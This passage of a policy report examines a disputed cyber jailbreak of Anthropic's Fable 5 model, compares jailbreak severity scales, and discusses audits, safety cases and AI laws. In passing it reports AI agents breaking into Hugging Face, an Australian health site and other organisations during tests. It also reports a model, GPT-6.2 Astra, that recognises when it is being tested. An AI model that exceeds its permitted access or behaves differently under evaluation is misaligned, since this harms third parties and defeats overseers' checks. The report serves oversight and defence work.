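Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Debugging and secure coding are on Anthropic's list of benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block. So Anthropic accepted more interference with ordinary work to stop something that, by its own account, was not dangerous. It most likely did so because it needed the controls lifted. It was also reportedly exploring a stock market listing later in the year, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly and to describe the jailbreak as minor.

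According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so its praise for the old safeguards would be strong evidence against the decision to restrict Fable 5. But Anthropic is summarising the researchers' opinion and does not describe their tests or results.

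Several other claims in the case also depend on one party's word.

| Claim | Source of the claim | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit | Anthropic's own tests | Outsiders repeating the tests on those models |
| The technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos | Anthropic | Trying it on flaws that only Mythos can find |
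| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Outside tests, including reworded versions |
| CAISI thinks the safeguards are extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | A statement and test results from CAISI |
| The government's response was out of line with the report | Moussouris, who got the report from Anthropic | Publication of Amazon's report |
| Fable 5 was dangerous enough to restrict | The administration | Its technical assessment of the jailbreak |

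FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 using fixed attacks, which is some independent evidence that its safeguards are strong. It found none for GPT-5.6 Sol either, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak could still be found for Fable 5 too.

Anthropic also promised the government that it would give officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with government testers, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for official research. Fortune (2026) interprets the offer as an attempt to address national security concerns in advance and avoid further release delays. Techzine reports that OpenAI held back the public release of its GPT-5.6 models in favour of a staggered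 one, apparently because of what had happened to Fable.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of a common measure for rating jailbreaks. Without one, developers have no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments have no agreed way to decide when to act. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

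Software security has long had a similar system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw in a program a score from 0 to 10. The scores help organisations with thousands of flaws decide which to repair first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS, and sees the proposal as a sign that AI developers have reached a conclusion that security teams reached long ago.

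Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
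| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using AI models. A jailbreak that impresses a professional hacker with its output but requires a very experienced prompter would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

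The assessor adds the four scores, and the sum sets a provisional level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each step meant a fourfold increase, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

Adding scores makes sense because adding on an exponential scale has the same effect as multiplying on an ordinary one. If one jailbreak helps an attacker twice as much as another and works on twice as many targets, it might do four times the damage. But a jailbreak that gives no help should do no damage however many targets it works on, and addition alone would not produce that result. Under a separate rule, Anthropic therefore stops scoring and rates a jailbreak 0 if its capability gain is zero.

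The assessor may raise the provisional level but may not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Other reasons are that the developer will not have a fix soon, or that the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

Anthropic has set out a response only for the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are actively using to devastate power grids or banks. The company would start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Its draft does not set a level at which governments should restrict a model, so officials who accepted every score could still disagree about what to do.

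### The same flaw at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a free logging component that a vast number of Java programs use. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Suppose somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then, so the capability gain is high, and an assessor might give it a 4, the highest score. If the technique works only on Log4Shell, its breadth is 0, and if the finder has told only the developer, its discoverability may also be 0. With those scores, the total is 4 plus the technique's score for ease. The assessor could still raise the resulting level, because the first discretionary reason covers unknown critical flaws in widely used software.

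Suppose somebody jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating, even if the technique is public and works first time. The model has done the same thing in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

CVSS measures how severe a flaw is for anyone who has not fixed it, whereas Anthropic's scale measures how much a jailbroken model adds to existing tools. Log4Shell's CVSS base score of 10 out of 10 therefore does not fall as scanners improve. A server that still has the flaw in 2026 is in as much danger as before, so a low jailbreak rating should not reassure its owner.

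### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework in November 2026 and invited comments until 21 December. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kumari explains that the framework is meant to give them a common way to measure attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the framework as a CVSS-style rating system that covers capability gain, scope and how easily an attacker can deploy the jailbreak. It has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. The main difference from Anthropic's draft is that the capability gain score limits how much the other three can contribute.

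Two hypothetical jailbreaks show why this matters. The first gives attackers only slight help and scores 1 for capability gain, but it scores 3 on each of the other three criteria. The second gives them a great deal of help and scores 3 for capability gain, but 1 on each of the others. Adding the scores gives the first jailbreak 10 points out of 12 and the second 6.

One simple way to set a limit would be to stop any component from scoring higher than the capability gain. The first jailbreak, which anyone can use to get slightly better phishing emails, would then fall to 4 points. The second, which helps experts break into well-defended systems, would stay at 6 and now rank above the first.

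The drawback of the limit is that slight help can do a lot of harm if enough people use it. Most of the attackers in developers' reports gained speed and scale rather than new kinds of attack. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this by giving its top score for capability gain to jailbreaks that greatly speed up experts. Any scale with such a limit needs a similar rule, or it will underrate automation.

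### Scoring the Amazon finding

On Anthropic's scale, the Amazon technique would score fairly high on three of the four axes. It turned up several vulnerabilities, so it would score above zero for breadth. Anthropic's source told Axios that the technique was relatively simple, so it would be easy to turn into an attack. It would have scored low for discoverability while only Amazon, Anthropic and the government knew about it, and much higher once news reports had described it.

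If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same, none of that affects the rating. The capability gain would be 0, and so would the overall level. The jailbreak that led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's leading public model would then be rated "informational" on Anthropic's scale. The Forum's method would probably also give it the lowest rating, because the other components can add little or nothing when the capability gain is 0.

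The two methods differ more if the technique gave attackers even slight help. Suppose both use the Forum's range of 0 to 3, and the technique scores 1 for capability gain and 2, 3 and 3 for the other components. Anthropic's method adds the scores, which gives 9 points out of 12. The limit described above gives 4.

Under simple addition, a small disagreement about capability gain could therefore move the finding from trivial to serious. The parties disagreed about capability gain, and Anthropic's published tests don't fully settle the question. A limit produces a more stable result, because a jailbreak gets a low rating whether it gives slight help or none. The Forum's design therefore looks better for a disputed case like Fable 5.

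Neither method would have resolved the dispute without better evidence. But a scale could have helped officials see that they needed to find out whether models already on the market could do the same things, and whether the technique worked on harder flaws. A competent testing team could probably have started testing both within days.

### Developers who grade their own flaws

The AI Frontiers essay, co-written by FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, criticizes developers for disputing the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report, setting their own response timelines, and grading reports against rubrics that outsiders can't see. Anthropic has partly addressed the last complaint by publishing its draft rubric, but it still decides the scores and has an obvious interest in keeping them low.

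The rule against lowering the provisional level gives only limited protection, because a company can still choose low scores before adding them up. A single 0 for capability gain ends the process, and in the Fable 5 case that 0 would have come from Anthropic's own tests.

Techzine complains more broadly that Anthropic is trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry. The Forum's involvement adds other authors, but the Forum is itself an association of developers. Its request for comments is useful only if comments from people who don't build AI models lead to changes in the framework.

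Anthropic's severity scale may also discourage responsible reporting. The company opened a programme to collect possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, where security researchers report flaws in return for rewards. It uses the scale to assess the impact of these reports, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal. The post describes this as a welcome change in how seriously companies take jailbreaks, and notes that OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT still excludes them.

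A jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and full marks if it is public. If rewards depend on the score, a researcher who keeps a jailbreak confidential would earn less for it than if it were public. Anthropic could avoid this by leaving discoverability out when it calculates rewards and using it only to decide how fast to respond. A low discoverability score is also partly a guess, since an attacker who has found the same technique won't report it.

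Ratings would be more credible if two assessors scored each serious jailbreak separately. One could be the developer and the other CAISI or an outside laboratory, and both could publish their scores for each component with a short account of their tests. If they disagreed, readers could see whether the disagreement was about capability gain or a less important component.

### The moving baseline

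Measuring capability gain against existing tools makes sense for deciding what to fix, since blocking something that a free model will do achieves little. But the baseline rises each time a developer releases a stronger model, so the same jailbreak gets a lower rating over time even if the attacks it enables do as much damage as ever. Ziosi and colleagues raise the same concern about marginal risk.

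The assessor also has to decide whether a competitor's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. Suppose two companies release models that can find a kind of flaw no other tool can, and somebody jailbreaks both in the same week. If jailbroken models count, each company could cite the other's model and score its own jailbreak at zero. A company with weak safeguards would also lower the ratings of its competitors' jailbreaks.

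Counting only tools that work without a jailbreak would close that loophole. The baseline would still have to include open-weight models such as Kimi K2.7, because anyone can remove their safeguards.

Every rating also needs a date, because a jailbreak that scored high in January might score zero by December if the baseline has risen. A developer comparing its ratings over several years could then see severity fall even if its safeguards hadn't improved. Recording what the jailbroken model could do in absolute terms, such as which tests it passed, would let later readers tell whether the safeguards had improved or the baseline had risen.

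### Jailbreaks outside cybersecurity

Both scales cover only cyber misuse, so neither can be used to rate a jailbreak that gets help with a biological weapon, although Anthropic built its first classifiers largely to prevent that. Anthropic's cyber classifiers also don't cover fraud, including deception that doesn't involve malware.

This partly overlaps with an older scheme, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework from the AI security company 0DIN, which Thal (2026) describes in *JEF Framework Expansion*. The framework covers illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. Each scoring module scores a jailbreak from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content the model produced, and these scores feed into a composite from 0 to 10.

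0DIN's scheme measures something different from capability gain. If a model recited a dangerous procedure from a public textbook, the answer could score high on 0DIN's scheme, but it would score low for capability gain on Anthropic's scale because the attacker could have found the procedure in the book. 0DIN's scheme is much easier to apply, because an assessor can compare the answer with a list of forbidden content without knowing what every other tool can do.

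Extending the newer scales to biology would therefore take more than adding a category, because the effect of a jailbreak is harder to measure there. An assessor can check whether a weaker model finds the same software flaw by running it on the same code, but to check whether a jailbroken model helps someone make a virus, researchers have to watch people try. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks and still left the size of the effect very uncertain.

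## What audits, standards and law could add

Anthropic tested the Fable 5 jailbreak, rated its severity and measured how well its own fix worked. The results may be right, but outsiders could check very little of the evidence. An auditor would see that evidence and publish a conclusion that other people could rely on.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for such audits. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before founding the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of AI companies. Under the plan, an auditor verifies a company's claims about safety and security. The auditor also judges the company's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Both tasks require information that isn't public.

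Most outside assessments today use public information and public products. Developers who allow more access usually do so under private contracts, and Brundage and colleagues point out that these developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published.

### What an auditor would check

An auditor checking Anthropic's claim that its new classifier blocks the reported Fable 5 technique in over 99% of cases would start with the test plan, the prompts and the dated results. From the dates, the auditor could tell whether Anthropic chose its pass mark before it saw the results. The same question remains open about OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

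Auditors can use interviews to learn what nobody wrote down. The engineers who ran a test know which runs they discarded and whether they cut the work short to meet a launch date. An auditor would also ask who could have delayed the release, and compare the answers with the minutes of the meeting that approved it.

An auditor can use logs of a safeguard's daily operation to confirm that a classifier ran on all the traffic it was supposed to cover, and to measure how long staff took to respond to its alerts. The coverage check is needed because a classifier can do well in the laboratory and still have been switched off by an engineer for some customers.

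The auditor then attacks the model once with its safeguards on and once with them off. Suppose the model gives useful answers to 80 of 100 harmful requests with the safeguards off, but only 4 with them on. The safeguards have stopped 95% of the useful answers. If the model could answer only 5 of the requests with the safeguards off, they would have stopped only one, and the public would be protected mainly by the model's lack of ability. A tester with ordinary customer access would get 4 answers in both cases, and so would have no warning that a more capable successor with the same safeguards could be dangerous.

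Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because risk comes from the way its software, computing hardware and management interact. A model can also do harm before its release. An audit of only OpenAI's public products in July 2026 might well have found nothing wrong, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a private test.

Under the plan, auditors would look at misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, the theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues think a company's audits should together cover all of these risks, though no single audit has to.

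### Four levels of assurance

The value of a clean audit depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can see how much that was.

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
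| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems and processes, taking still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | All of this, with enough certainty to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 for those closest to the state of the art. In an interview for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss a scale whose top level is "treaty-grade verification", which would be strong enough for rival governments to rely on.

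AAL-1 might have been enough for much of the Fable 5 dispute, because an auditor with Amazon's report could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. Auditing the Hugging Face attack would have required at least AAL-2, because the auditor would have needed to know how OpenAI ran its private tests.

Rozenshtein and Brundage also discuss the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI company could similarly give auditors a better-guarded version of its model than customers get. Auditors can make this harder by comparing the system they tested with the one recorded in the company's production logs.

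A model that recognises tests by itself is harder to deal with. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor, though OpenAI may not have intended it. An honest company can then hand over every record and still give the auditor misleading results. Auditors could check for this by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do.

Audits also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so an annual audit could have covered one and missed the other. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They would have auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. Governance changes slowly enough for periodic reviews, with an extra review after a new release or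 a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover settings that can change overnight.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can already be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation uses to manage its AI. An accredited outside certifier reads the organisation's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. Certificates normally last three years, and the certifier visits each year in between. Anthropic has held a certificate since January 2025.

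The certificate is good evidence that a company has a working process for assessing risks, assigning responsibility, auditing itself and correcting the problems it finds. That has some value, because many AI developers' frameworks don't mention internal audits.

A certificate is very weak evidence of a safeguard's strength. The standard behind it sets no limit on how often jailbreaks may succeed, and the certifier doesn't have to attack the model. The developer also decides which of the standard's controls apply to it, though it has to justify leaving any out. A developer could therefore hold a valid certificate even if an outsider could get past its filters for a few hundred dollars, provided that it had assessed this risk, made someone responsible for it and followed its own procedures.

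Anthropic already held its certificate when its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests in 2026. Good management should make such mistakes rarer, but nobody can tell from the certificate how rare they are.

### Safety cases for safeguards

A safety case deals more directly with whether a safeguard is strong enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The developer starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones that people can test.

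The simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability to help with the harm. The DeepMind paper calls this an inability safety case. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to argue from its safeguards instead. The argument from inability is becoming unavailable to the leading developers, and Anthropic has already given up a version of it for biology.

The UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in February 2025, which set out five steps. The developer first states what its safeguards have to achieve, which keeps it from fitting the requirement to the evidence later. It then describes the safeguards it will use, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how it will keep checking them after release, and uses the evidence and the plan to justify its conclusion.

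*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through the argument for a hypothetical developer. The developer's red team estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer feeds that estimate into a model of how many attackers would be put off and how much harm the rest would do, then compares the result with a threshold. After release, the developer keeps monitoring so that it can act before the risk rises too far.

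### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how such an argument works. Suppose 300 people a year want to use a model for a cyberattack that would cause $10 million in damage. Finding a jailbreak would take them 100 hours on average, but each gives up after 20. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, about 18% of them find one (1 − e^(−20/100)).

Suppose the developer catches 80% of those people in time. For the rest, the model raises the chance of carrying out the attack from 2% to 5%, an uplift of 3 percentage points. The expected extra harm each year is:

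*N* × *J* × (1 − *d*) × *u* × *H* = 300 × 0.18 × 0.2 × 0.03 × $10 million ≈ $3.3 million

Here *N* is the number of attackers, *J* the share who find a jailbreak, *d* the share the developer catches, *u* the uplift and *H* the damage from one attack. Without safeguards, the figure would be $90 million. If the tolerance is $5 million a year, the safeguards are good enough.

But every input is uncertain. The next table changes one at a time and keeps the others at their best guess.

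| Input | Best guess | Range | Expected extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a jailbreak | 100 hours | 200 down to 50 hours | $1.7 million to $5.9 million |
| Number of attackers | 300 | 100 to 900 | $1.1 million to $9.8 million |
| Share caught in time | 80% | 90% down to 60% | $1.6 million to $6.5 million |
| Uplift | 3 points | 0 to 10 points | $0 to $10.9 million |

Any of the four could push the result over the tolerance, but uplift is the least certain. A red team can time how long a jailbreak takes, although criminals may be slower or faster than the testers. A developer can estimate its detection rate by having staff pose as attackers. But it can't count the attackers it never noticed, so the number of attackers is much less certain, and a ninefold range is not extreme.

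Uplift is even harder to estimate. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left a wide range of possible effects, and hacking has no randomised trial of comparable quality. A developer can therefore defend almost any estimate within a wide range, and in this example whether the model passes depends on which estimate the developer chooses. An assessor should ask for the whole range rather than accept a single figure.

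The calculation also assumes that each attacker has to find a jailbreak alone. If somebody publishes one, nearly all 300 attackers can use it, and the harm runs at $18 million a year until the developer fixes it. If the fix takes up to one month, the year's total comes to about $4.5 million, which is still under the tolerance. If it takes two months, the total is $5.7 million. The developer's response time can matter as much as the strength of its filters, and the safety case should include it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* assumes a response time of one month, but that figure is arbitrary, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

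### The laws compared

No law in force requires developers to prove in quite this way that their safeguards work. Some laws require companies to publish and follow a safety framework, and EU law also lets officials examine the models.

| Rule | What the check covers | Who checks | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Risk assessment, safeguards and security for the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
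| California's SB 53 | The company's own framework, its public reports and serious incidents | State agencies, with enforcement by the attorney general | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar set of duties | State officials | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Safety and internal controls | Internal and external auditors | September 2026 | None |
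| Embedded evaluators | Safety work inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators | Promised in September 2026 | None |

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act imposes the duties, and the Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or take it off the market. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3% would be $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

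The Code also calls for developers to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers who search but can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is reasonable while the field is small, but it means a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule.

These laws have already affected what companies write. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the four subjects that the EU Code singles out: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also has a section on "critical safety incidents", a term from SB 53.

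A framework that complies with the law may not make a model safe. METR (2025) published an example framework that any company may copy, drawn mainly from the EU Code and partly from SB 53, but warned that it does not believe the text reduces risks to acceptable levels.

SB 53's main weakness is that each company writes the framework the state judges it against. The law doesn't require an outside audit, although developers have to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. The law's effect depends a lot on how strictly officials interpret it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

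Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. In California, SB 813 proposed in 2025 that the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits, which would give companies a reason to seek certification but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, also in California, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which would make a lenient auditor easier to spot.

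Australia has announced mandatory rules but has not drafted them. On 10 November 2026, after one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian health website, the government said that companies developing the most advanced AI would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce the rules with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the announcement gives no start date and doesn't define which companies or models the rules would cover.

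### Voluntary checks

Six technology chief executives, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House accord with President Trump in September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord focuses largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but leaves room for regulation. Trump has encouraged "self-policing". A signatory would face no legal consequence for hiring a friendly auditor for just a week.

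In the same month, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November making this a legal requirement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and that the government could block models that independent tests found unsafe. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei says Anthropic has already taken many of the steps he proposes, and that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

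Embedded evaluators could notice problems that an annual visit would miss. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in July 2026 might have asked why a test of hacking ability was running without safeguards. METR and Redwood set an encouraging precedent in their pilot review of OpenAI by finding new vulnerabilities and publishing them.

But the arrangement's value depends on its terms. An evaluator who can see everything but needs the company's permission to publish provides little assurance to outsiders, and a company that can end the arrangement at will can do so when the findings become embarrassing. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators said the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

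Customers and insurers could put pressure on AI developers without a new law. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AVERI thinks both could lead to audits. An insurer that has to pay for an AI-assisted attack has a financial reason to check whether the safeguards work. Pressure from insurers would work best for large losses that fall on an identifiable policyholder, and less well for a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments also require audits when they buy AI systems, with stricter ones for health and defence.

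### What Washington might require

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would give most of this work to the federal government. Government bodies including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy's laboratories would set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level. The proposal bases this system on how the United States classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months.

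Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the companies' facilities and models. The proposal compares them to the officials who supervise large banks and nuclear plants, and to the Pentagon staff who watch weapons being built in contractors' factories. The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

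The third part applies to AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Companies would have to document the risks, get independent tests before deployment, and tell the government about known limitations and serious incidents. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk, recklessly ignored warnings, or misrepresented its model could face civil penalties.

The hazard scale would fix a fault in the present system, in which each developer decides for itself what counts as dangerous. But to place a model on the scale, the government would still need the same uncertain measurements of ability and uplift that a safety case needs. Six months is a short time for several agencies to agree on those measurements.

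The proposal is also less clear about enforcement than about inspection. It doesn't specify whether an examiner who found weak safeguards could stop a release. Its penalties are written for defence AI, so a developer that misled an examiner about a public chatbot might not face them. A bill based on the proposal would have to settle both points.

Congress has several other proposals to choose from. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a weak final version could leave Californians with less protection than they have now. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell set out a broader framework of six principles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive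 Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

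Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, but Trump remains president and dislikes measures that might slow the AI industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because of divided government. Until a law passes, federal oversight of safeguards depends largely on companies' cooperation.

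### Objections to audits

An AI developer that pays its auditor can also replace it. Financial auditing has the same problem. The American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees on top of the audit fees, and Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them.

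Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would impose a waiting period on anyone moving between an auditor and a developer. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a favourable auditor. These measures would help, but as long as the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid offending it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. One would be for a regulator to collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors.

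The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve quickly. An auditor needs to understand machine learning, computer security, weapons risks and corporate governance, and developers compete to hire the same specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations team up so that no single one needs every skill, and that an accreditation scheme recognise different specialities and levels.

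The shortage of auditors is less daunting because there are few companies to audit. If each of the nine developers in the *AI Safety Index* needed 15 auditors for four months a year, the work would take 45 good full-time auditors, who would be difficult but possible to find. If a law suddenly extended the same audit to hundreds of smaller companies, unqualified people would probably fill the gap.

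Developers also worry, with some reason, about leaks from auditors, who might hold working jailbreaks, private conversations between users and a model, or details that would help someone steal the model's files. But companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues propose similar controls, such as letting only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise records that nobody outside the company should read in full. This needs care, because the auditor would have to trust the summary.

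Too much confidentiality can let a company hide bad results. Under the AVERI plan, the public would get a shortened or redacted report, while the board, the executives and in some cases the regulator would get the full one. A regulator who has read the full version can tell whether the company cut a passage to protect a secret or to hide a failure.

Auditors may also complete a checklist without finding out whether the safeguards work, as ISO/IEC 42001 allows. Brundage and colleagues recognize this danger and would let auditors choose their own tests and widen an investigation when something looks wrong. They also want funders to pay for independent reviews of the audits' quality. A reviewer could have a second team attack a model that an auditor had just passed. If the team found an easy jailbreak within a day, that would cast doubt on the audit.

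The remaining objection is that governments might lock developers into today's methods by writing them into law. Safeguards have changed quickly. Anthropic replaced its separate classifiers with a cheaper combined system within about a year, and a 2025 law requiring separate classifiers would have hindered that change. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a slower route, in which the institute works out good practice with developers and others before anyone turns it into a formal standard. The institute says it is not trying to mandate requirements. According to Ferreira, the Frontier Model Forum similarly advises against relying on its draft jailbreak scale while comments are still open.

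Waiting for a mature standard also has a drawback, because developers keep releasing models in the meantime. A government can avoid much of the problem by specifying the required result and letting developers choose the method. It could require, for example, that a competent independent team fail to find a universal jailbreak within a set number of hours. Developers could then change their safeguards whenever they liked, and the regulator could raise the number of hours as attackers improved.
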